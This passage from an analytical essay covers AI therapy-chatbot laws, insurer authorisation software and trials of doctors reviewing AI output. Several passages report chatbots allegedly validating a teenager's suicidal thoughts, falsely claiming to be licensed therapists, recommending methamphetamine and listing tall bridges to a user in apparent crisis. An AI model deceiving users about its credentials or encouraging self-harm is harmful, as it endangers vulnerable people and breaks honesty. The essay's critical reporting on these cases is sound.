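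Some of the worst alleged harms involve chatbots not designed for therapy. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903* (2026), an analysis of a similar bill, describes several lawsuits. One alleges that ChatGPT validated 16-year-old Adam Raine's suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from seeking help from his family. In another, Sewell Setzer III's mother alleges that a chatbot on the role-playing site Character.AI falsely claimed to have been a licensed therapist since 1999. Both boys died by suicide. The Illinois ban would apply much more easily to the chatbot that allegedly posed as a therapist than to ChatGPT.

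Existing laws may also apply to chatbots that pose as therapists. Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May 2026 over chatbots that posed as licensed professionals. Reporters then found chatbots on five other sites that gave false Pennsylvania medical licence numbers when prompted (White, 2026, *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*).

### Nevada, California and the courts

Nevada's law took effect a month before Illinois's and focuses on what companies claim and intend. Companies may not suggest that an AI system is a therapist or doctor, or offer one "specifically programmed" to provide professional mental health care. That wording excludes general chatbots from the ban more clearly than the Illinois text does. The maximum fine is $15,000 per violation, according to *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* by Moen (2026), an app maker.

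Rhode Island copied the Illinois law almost word for word in June 2026, and Vermont passed its own version the same month. Tennessee prohibits only advertising AI as a qualified mental health professional. Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI and prohibits companies from selling what users type. Because these laws differ in what they prohibit, counts of the bans also differ. Moen found four states that prohibit AI therapy without a licensed professional, while *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) also includes Tennessee, Colorado and Maine.

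California's legislature passed its bill, SB 903, with one vote against it on the final readings, but the governor vetoed it on 30 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). The version the Assembly committee considered in July differed from the Illinois Act in two useful ways. It would have let AI communicate therapeutically with patients if the FDA had approved it for that purpose. It would also have made employers responsible for complying with the law when they chose the AI, whereas in Illinois a therapist bears full responsibility even for a tool the clinic imposed.

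The bans also face a constitutional question, because therapy consists largely of speech. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the US Supreme Court ruled 8–1 against Colorado's ban on "conversion therapy", which tries to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity. Law360's *Case Challenging Ban On 'Conversion Therapy' Reopened* says the ban discriminated against a counsellor's viewpoint. The Illinois Act restricts who may conduct therapy, regardless of what they say, so that ruling does not settle whether the Act is constitutional. A case brought by the therapist Elizabeth Brokamp threatens the Act more directly. She argues that requiring a licence for talk therapy violates free speech. She won in a federal trial court in Washington, DC, and the case is on appeal, according to Reason's *Does the First Amendment protect the right to practice therapy* (2026). If courts accepted her argument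 generally, Illinois could hardly defend a ban that depends on therapists needing a licence.

### The Therabot trial

Illinois lawmakers acted a few months after Heinz and colleagues published the first randomised trial of a generative AI therapy chatbot in *NEJM AI* in March 2025. The researchers had developed the chatbot, Therabot, at Dartmouth College. They recruited 210 adults with significant symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 of them Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

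Among participants with depression, scores on a standard questionnaire fell on average by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list. Anxiety and eating concerns also improved more with Therabot, and the advantage was still present at eight weeks. Participants rated their bond with the chatbot about as highly as patients usually rate their bond with a therapist. This is some evidence against Weizenbaum's fear that machine therapy would make people feel like objects.

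A waiting list is a fair comparison for someone who would otherwise get no help, but it does not show how Therabot compares with a therapist. Another 2025 trial, by Spytska, compared a different chatbot, Friend, with therapists among 104 women with anxiety disorders in Ukrainian war zones. Anxiety fell by 30–35% with the chatbot and by 45–50% with three therapy sessions a week. Few health services could offer that many sessions, so the chatbot did well for its cost, but therapists helped the women more.

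The Therabot trial is also too small to establish safety. Even if none of the 106 users had been seriously harmed, the 3/n rule used for prescription renewals would not rule out serious harm to 1 in 35. The researchers excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis, who are probably most at risk. Staff also monitored the conversations and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies.

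Monitoring like that seems a sensible way to introduce such a chatbot, but the Act forbids a licensed psychologist in Illinois to let AI communicate therapeutically with her clients, even if she reads every message. The Act also has no exemption for research, whereas SB 903 had one.

Other tests support the legislature's caution. The Daily Herald reports that one chatbot recommended methamphetamine to a fictional addict. When researchers posed as someone who had just lost a job and asked about tall bridges, several chatbots simply listed some. Those models are now old, and current ones probably respond better, but someone in crisis may be using a cheap app built on an older model.

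Many people who might use a therapy chatbot also have no therapist. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, nearly half of American adults with mental health needs report barriers to care, such as cost and scarcity. The committee also describes Woebot, an earlier therapy chatbot that used pre-written replies. In a two-week study of 70 students, those who used it ended with less depression and anxiety. The app served about 1.5 million people before it closed in 2025, partly because of difficulties with FDA authorisation and partly because of competition from ChatGPT. Strict rules for products marketed as therapy can therefore push people towards general chatbots that nobody has tested as therapy.

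### Protecting patients and protecting jobs

*Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), a press release from the state regulator, IDFPR, says the Act will protect patients "while also protecting the jobs" of thousands of providers. The Illinois branch of the National Association of Social Workers helped shape the Act. In California, associations of psychologists and family therapists co-sponsored SB 903 with a healthcare workers' union, while technology and telehealth companies opposed it.

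Therapists have an interest in keeping their work, but they may still be right about the dangers of chatbots, and may know more about those dangers than anyone else. A ban meant for safety should end for any chatbot that proves safe and effective, whereas one meant to protect jobs should get stricter as chatbots improve and take more work from therapists. Under the Illinois Act, no chatbot can qualify, however good its trial results, so in time the law will look more like job protection. SB 903's exception for tools approved by the FDA fits the safety argument better.

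Protecting jobs also seems less urgent when therapists have more potential clients than they can see. A better argument for protecting them is that a state needs enough practising therapists to treat patients whom chatbots cannot help, and to take the work back if chatbots fail. Illinois could keep enough therapists in practice by funding training and clinic posts, which would also help patients who are waiting now.

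### Approval by machine, refusal by a clinician

American health insurers often require *prior authorisation*, meaning a doctor must get the insurer's approval before providing a treatment. The insurer can refuse if it decides the treatment is not medically necessary. Under SB 1120, AI and other software "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on that ground. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may do so. Software that helps with these reviews must also consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and may not rely solely on group data.

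The law allows software to approve a request by itself, or to refuse a claim for non-medical reasons, such as a lapsed policy. Mistaken refusals of this kind can also harm patients, but they are usually easier to prove because a patient can, for example, show a receipt for the premium.

A dispute involving UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, made such laws topical. The company runs Medicare Advantage plans, private versions of the public insurance programme for older people. Its subsidiary naviHealth used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long a patient would need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota. One of the patients, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. His family says UnitedHealth stopped paying for his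 care too early, and that they paid for about a year of it themselves.

The families' lawsuit alleges that nH Predict has an error rate of 90%, based on their claim that patients win more than nine in ten appeals. They also say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. At that rate, 1,000 refusals would lead to two appeals, and the 90% figure would not measure errors in the other 998. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far lower. But with so few appeals, the insurer could also be making many mistakes that nobody corrects.

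UnitedHealth says that the tool only guides care and that its clinicians make coverage decisions under Medicare's criteria. The families allege that the company pressed employees to keep patients' stays close to the tool's prediction. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to continue, partly because UnitedHealth had promised in its policy documents that clinical staff would make the decisions. The judge did not find that the allegations were true.

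SB 1120 would probably not have helped Lokken even in California, because federal rules largely displace state law for Medicare Advantage. Those rules already required a suitably qualified clinician to review a refusal on medical grounds. If the families are right, this requirement failed because the clinicians deferred to the prediction. nH Predict's output would then count as the decision itself under the reasoning of the SCHUFA ruling on credit scores.

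### When the asymmetry is justified

Treating approvals and refusals differently makes sense when a wrong refusal does more damage and is harder to discover. An insurer loses money when its software wrongly approves two more weeks of rehabilitation, so it has a strong reason to improve the software, but a wrong refusal saves the insurer money and may send a frail patient home too soon. Requiring a clinician for refusals adds a human check where the insurer has the least incentive to find its own mistakes. Routine approvals can still be immediate, so the requirement causes patients little delay.

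The argument is weaker where approval can harm the patient. A needless operation carries the risks of surgery, and the main danger of Doctronic's software in Utah is a renewal it should have refused. Where beds or organs are scarce, approving one patient means refusing another. In these cases, a clinician should check the approvals too, or at least a sample of the riskiest.

Medicare now reserves some denials for licensed clinicians in its traditional, government-run programme, which had required little prior authorisation. The WISeR model (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private companies use AI to review requests for selected treatments, including skin substitutes, nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees, but only licensed clinicians can refuse them. These treatments are a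 reasonable place to start, because some are costly, open to fraud or of doubtful benefit. But Medicare pays the companies a share of the spending they prevent, so the clinicians responsible for protecting patients from wrongful refusals work for businesses that earn more when requests are refused.

### Signing without reading

A clinician can satisfy such laws without looking at the patient's file. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at another insurer, Cigna, had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said the reporting misrepresented a simple claims-checking system that did not use AI. A law that only requires a doctor to make the decision would be hard to enforce against one who signs that fast, because a licensed doctor would still have signed the refusal.

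The rule that lets software approve requests but not refuse them can encourage doctors to review requests in name only. Suppose software receives 1,000 requests, approves 900 and sends the other 100 to a doctor. The doctor soon learns that the software has flagged a problem with every request they see. If 20 of the 100 patients need the treatment, a doctor who always agrees with the software will refuse all 20.

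An insurer could test whether its reviewers read the requests they refuse by mixing in some, unmarked, for care that independent doctors have already judged necessary. A reviewer who refuses those as readily as the rest is probably not reading. Regulators could require such tests, along with records of how long each review took and what in the patient's file justified the refusal. They could have outside doctors recheck a random sample of refusals, since the patients who appeal are too few and too unusual to show how often the insurer is wrong. Paying reviewers the same whether they approve or refuse would remove one reason to sign quickly, but only if their employer did not profit from refusals.

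## Trials of doctors working with AI

A law that makes a clinician sign every refusal protects patients only if clinicians notice when the software is wrong. Rules on discharge letters, certified translations and court filings also depend on the people who sign them noticing its errors. Researchers have tested whether doctors notice such errors by comparing how well doctors alone, AI alone, and doctors using AI make decisions.

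### Breast screening with fewer readers

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram (breast X-ray). The MASAI trial tested whether software could choose which mammograms need the second radiologist. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, the software scored each woman's risk of cancer from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

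In MASAI, a radiologist still read every mammogram, but the AI determined whether a second person would read it too. The number of readings fell by 44%, so nearly nine in ten women in the AI group must have had one human reading instead of two.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The detection rates below come from an earlier analysis of the same women, described in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis.

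| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The researchers set out to show that AI would not raise the rate of these cancers by more than 20%, and it did not. There were 82 with AI and 93 without. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more with AI, so the claim of fewer missed cancers in the headline of Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* is too strong.

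The gain in sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, also needs careful interpretation. Screening with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared between screenings. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been found within two years without AI support. Finding them early may save lives, or it may lead to treatment for tumours that would never have caused harm. The trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis, so its results cannot show how often each happens.

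Even with these doubts, MASAI is hard to reconcile with the idea that more human checking is always safer. Most women in the AI group had their mammograms read by one radiologist instead of two, and screening worked at least as well.

### When a reviewer adds errors

A reviewer can catch a machine's mistakes but can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Let *e* be the machine's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides. The error rate after review is

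e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

Suppose a reviewer corrects half of the errors and wrongly overrides 2% of the correct outputs. These figures are illustrative.

| Machine's error rate | Errors the reviewer misses | Errors the reviewer adds | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.5% | 1.94% | 3.44% |
| 10% | 5% | 1.8% | 6.8% |

The same reviewer makes a mediocre machine much more accurate but a good one slightly less accurate. Review reduces errors only if the machine's error rate, *e*, is greater than w/(c + w), about 3.8% here. If the machine erred only 1% of the time, four out of five of this reviewer's overrides would be mistakes.

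*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 dermatology doctors on 16 multiple-choice questions each. The doctors answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, an AI system that cites medical sources, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

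That is a large improvement for the doctors, but if they are treated as CORA's reviewers, they added more errors than they corrected. The published counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, or 12.5%. The doctors ended with the right answer in 31 of those 92, so *c* was about 34%. They ended with the wrong answer in 67 of the 644 decisions where CORA was right, so *w* was about 10%. The formula then gives a final error rate of 17.4%, higher than CORA's own. With these values of *c* and *w*, review would help only if the machine erred more than about 24% of the time.

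The formula counts every error equally, but patients would consider some errors worse than others. A doctor who stops one fatal overdose and adds three needless blood tests has increased the number of errors but done more good than harm. The rates *c* and *w* also depend on how much time reviewers have and what they can see. The dermatologists were answering exam-style questions, and a doctor who can examine the patient's skin might catch many more errors. The formula is therefore not enough to decide whether to have a reviewer, but it identifies the rates a hospital would need to measure first.

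### AI alone, doctors alone and both together

The pattern in the dermatology study is common. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled results from more than 100 experiments in many fields. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by a small but statistically significant 0.23 standard deviations. The combination did better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but adding a person made the result worse when the AI was better, as the review formula predicts for an accurate machine.

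*AutoAnalysis* (2026) updates this work with AI agents that find the studies, read them and extract the numbers. It estimates the gap at 0.35 standard deviations. The two estimates overlap, so they do not prove that combinations are getting worse. But if AI keeps improving and people stay the same, one would expect adding a person to do harm in more experiments.

Trials show that doctors can perform well below an AI system even when it helps them. In a 2024 trial that Sánchez reviews, Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult written cases, and access to GPT-4 hardly changed their scores. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave the same cases to 70 doctors, but built a version of GPT-4 that compared its reasoning with the doctor's and pointed out disagreements.

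| Study | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues (means) | 75% | 82–85% | 87% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

The doctors in the later trial did not beat the AI, but they came close enough that the difference was not statistically significant, so a better way of working together evidently helps.

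*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used a newer model and more realistic cases, based on questions that family doctors and other generalists had sent to specialists. In the randomised study, 101 American doctors each wrote treatment plans for six cases: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any tool they liked. Specialists had rated thousands of possible actions in advance by how much good or harm they would do. Doctors did better with AI than without it, but scored lower than many AI systems working alone.

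The main reason seems to be that doctors often left out suitable tests or treatments that the model had suggested. They exchanged fewer than two rounds of messages with it on average. If they had added all of its suggestions to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than GPT-5.4. The doctors therefore knew things that were missing from the model's suggestions, and a hospital that removed them would lose that knowledge.

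AI has also done well on records from real patients. According to the medical reference service epocrates, an April 2026 study in *Science* covered 76 emergency department cases. At the first assessment, when little information was available, the model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67.1% of cases, against 50.0% and 55.3% for two experienced doctors. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) notes that the AI worked only from the electronic health record.

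The models in all these trials are out of date, and current ones would probably do better alone. But in each trial, somebody had already talked to the patients, decided what mattered and typed it into the record. If a nurse in the emergency study had failed to write down that a man's pain spread to his jaw, both the doctors and the model would have been misled, and only a doctor who met him could have asked about it. The trials therefore support delegating the reasoning about a written case much more strongly than delegating the whole consultation.

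### Doctors given wrong advice

A reviewer matters most when the machine is wrong, and average scores do not show what happens then. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. The 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. Half of the doctors got the advice unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had planted serious errors in the advice on three of the cases.

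Doctors with the unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average and those with the faulty advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the planted errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. Using the advice was optional, and about 70% of the participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

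The trial shows that a 20-hour course is not enough to make doctors dependable reviewers. It had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat. It also had no group without AI, so it does not show that doctors did worse with faulty advice than with none.

Sánchez describes a starker result from Dratsch and colleagues, who had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and the least experienced radiologists' fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Accuracy may not fall by the same amount in a hospital, because software in clinical use is wrong far less often and no patient depended on the answers in the study.

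AI can also mislead doctors by leaving something out. In a British study, ten mammogram readers found 71% of certain cancers without AI but only 39% when they used an AI that had failed to mark those cancers. The sample is tiny, but the result matters because omissions are also the main fault of language models. Wu and colleagues found that more than 80% of the severe errors in AI treatment plans were omissions. A doctor can question a drug that appears in a plan, but has to notice unprompted that a test is missing, or that a discharge letter leaves out an abnormal blood result.

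Doctors do not always defer to AI. In the dermatology study, doctors who had first answered correctly resisted wrong advice 65% of the time. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, found that doctors who had received a chatbot's report wrote notes much like those of doctors who had not, which suggests that they were not copying the report. Similar notes could also mean that the doctors took little from it. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, doctors received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert, and their accuracy suffered about equally. Replacing the AI with a confident senior colleague would therefore leave much of the problem in place.

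Much of the difference between tasks may come from how hard the AI's advice is to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research in which people deferred to AI more when its output was harder to verify. A radiologist can look again at a marked spot in seconds. Checking a diagnosis of a rare autoimmune disease takes nearly as much work as making it, so a busy doctor has a strong reason to accept it.

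### Colonoscopy after the AI is switched off

Even a diligent reviewer needs the skill to recognise an error. AI4People warned in 2018 that doctors could lose such skills, and researchers have since begun to measure the loss in colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen, and in one randomised trial this raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

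A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, looked at how 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without such a system after becoming used to it. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they found them in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without AI (22.4%). If the drop was real and due to the AI, the doctors missed adenomas they would previously have found in about one in 17 of these patients.

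The study was not randomised, so the patients examined without AI in the second period may have differed from the earlier ones. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. The doctors might have been paying less attention when the AI was off, which would be easier to reverse than a loss of ability.

A larger Norwegian study found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterward, with no significant change. Less experienced doctors found more with AI (39.5%, up from 31.9%). After they stopped using it, their rate was not significantly different from their rate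 before AI.

The Norwegian study is better designed, because it followed the same doctors through planned stages, but it does not refute the Polish one. AI did not help the experienced Norwegian doctors find more growths, so they may never have come to depend on it. The study also left out growths smaller than 5 mm, where one would expect dependence to show because AI helps considerably with small adenomas. AI may even improve trainees' skills. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach et al., 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies, although the study included only six people.

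Deskilling is a plausible risk, but there is little evidence either way. The risk does not justify banning a tool that finds more adenomas, but a hospital that relies on its doctors to check the tool, or to take over when it breaks down, should find out whether they can still do so.

### The person who takes the blame

Review is nominal when *c* and *w* are both close to zero. The error rate is then about *e*, the same as the machine's alone, and the reviewer adds only a signature. This can happen even when no one is lazy. A doctor with 30 seconds per letter cannot compare it with the notes, and one who has found nothing wrong in 200 letters will expect nothing wrong in the next. As with loan officers and credit scores, a high agreement rate, like the one in Utah's prescription pilot, does not show whether review is nominal.

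The person who signs off on a decision can still be blamed when something goes wrong. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the company behind it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions they had seldom practised. They made serious mistakes, but blaming the crash only on pilot error leaves out the automation that had put them in that position.

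Sánchez notes that a doctor may be liable for a misdiagnosis after following a wrong AI recommendation, but may also be liable for ignoring a correct one. The body that handles negligence claims for the NHS in England has reportedly received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. A non-delegable duty like the one in *Woodland* would let the patient recover damages from the hospital, but a regulator could still discipline the doctor named on the letter.

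These grounds do not excuse every reviewer. A solicitor who has a week to check five citations and does not look them up has full control and deserves the blame. Elish's idea applies when the reviewer lacked the time, information or authority to do better, and a fair inquiry would check for those limits before considering who signed.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He argued that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. Worse, he said, the promise of oversight makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and lets agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for it. Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all, produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and then submit both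 to public scrutiny.

The medical trials support Green's demand for evidence more than they support his pessimism about people. Human reviewers in the dermatology study caught about a third of the machine's errors, which would be valuable if the machine were less accurate. Under Green's proposal, a hospital would have to prove that its reviewers are effective before it could use software that outperforms them, and patients would keep getting less accurate care while it gathered the proof. Hospitals should therefore face the same burden of proof for keeping their current arrangement, which they seldom have to justify.

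### Making review work

The usual remedy for automation bias is to have the doctor decide before seeing the machine's answer. Everett and colleagues tested this and found no significant difference in overall scores, which were 82% when the doctor went first and 85% when the AI did. Doctors did better on final diagnoses and next steps when the AI went first. One possible reason is that the doctor's answers also influenced the AI's. When the AI received the doctor's three suspected diagnoses before giving its own, its list included all three in 48% of sampled cases, against 3% when it went first.

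An independent reading works only if neither side sees the other's answer. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. A mammogram with a high AI score went to a conference of radiologists even if both readers had passed it. A disagreement then leads to a discussion instead of an override, which should keep *w* low. But every mammogram still needs two radiologists, so this arrangement loses most of the time that MASAI saved.

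Another common remedy is to have the AI explain its answers or cite its sources. In the dermatology study, doctors were more likely to change their answers when a citation seemed to support CORA's, whether CORA was right or wrong. Doctors who had answered wrongly adopted CORA's correct answer 77% of the time if they thought a citation supported it, and 34% of the time if they did not. When CORA was wrong, doctors who had been right abandoned their answer in 15 of 23 cases where a citation seemed to support CORA, and in 2 of 25 where none did.

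A hospital could measure *c* directly by planting known mistakes in the reviewer's queue, as an insurer could with its own reviewers, and removing any the reviewer misses before they reach a patient. Airports already test screeners this way by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. If a reviewer catches 50 of 100 planted mistakes, the true rate is probably between 40% and 60%, which is precise enough to distinguish real review from nominal review. The planted mistakes have to resemble the ones the software makes, including omissions, or the hospital will measure the wrong skill. The Pakistani trial was in effect a test of this kind, and the trained doctors did poorly on it.

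Sampling means checking some cases thoroughly instead of checking every case briefly. In the eight hours or so that a doctor needs to spend 30 seconds on each of 1,000 discharge letters, the doctor could compare 50 letters with the full notes at ten minutes each. The other 950 patients get no individual check, so sampling suits errors that staff can still correct. It is much better than brief checks at finding faults that no single case reveals. Sánchez gives the example of a widely used American program that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it, but doctors who saw one alert at a time could not tell how often it was wrong. An independent study of 38,455 hospital stays later found that it missed two-thirds of cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false.

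Wu and colleagues expect health systems to move towards auditing, because they think reviewing every output doesn't scale and demands more attention than people can sustain. They also tested AI reviewers, and found that a model improved results more when it checked another company's model than when it checked itself, although the strength of the final reviewer mattered more. AI review could catch omissions with little human effort, but people would still have to check a sample to find out whether the AI reviewer was missing the same things as the AI it reviewed.

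Practice without AI is the obvious remedy for deskilling, but no trial has yet shown how much of it doctors need. A hospital could switch off its colonoscopy AI on randomly chosen days, which would keep doctors in practice and measure their skill. But on those days, doctors might miss adenomas that the AI would have found. Radiologists can avoid this risk by practising on old scans with known outcomes. Practising on recorded colonoscopies would preserve doctors' ability to spot growths, but perhaps not their ability to steer the camera to them.

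### Time for patients

Radiologists in MASAI did 44% fewer readings, which seems to support the claim, common among AI's advocates, that it will free doctors to spend more time with patients. Jessie Gommers, lead author of the final analysis, said in a comment quoted by AJMC that radiologists could focus on other clinical tasks, which might shorten waiting times. That is a reasonable hope, but the trial did not test what radiologists did with the time they saved.

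The AI also saved less work than the percentage suggests. Reading about 53,000 mammograms twice takes 106,000 readings, and 44% of that is about 47,000. At an assumed 50 readings an hour, the AI saved roughly 930 hours, or about half a year of one radiologist's work. It also found extra cancers, so about 74 more women needed treatment, which is worthwhile but takes doctors' time. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* adds that the operator decides how much work to save by choosing which scores get a second reader, so the software alone does not determine the saving.

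Careful review also uses up some of the time that AI saves. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, cases took 92 seconds longer when the doctor went first, after the researchers excluded participants who had not followed the instructions. For a doctor who sees 30 patients a day, that adds 46 minutes. A hospital can save more time by letting its doctors skim, but then the review is only nominal.

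The hospital decides how to use any remaining time, and may schedule more scans, cut posts or lengthen appointments. Radiologists who read screening mammograms rarely meet the patients, so the benefit to patients depends on whether managers move staff or money to work that involves seeing them. A hospital that wants to claim the software has freed doctors to spend more time with patients could record how many minutes they spend with each one before and after installing it.
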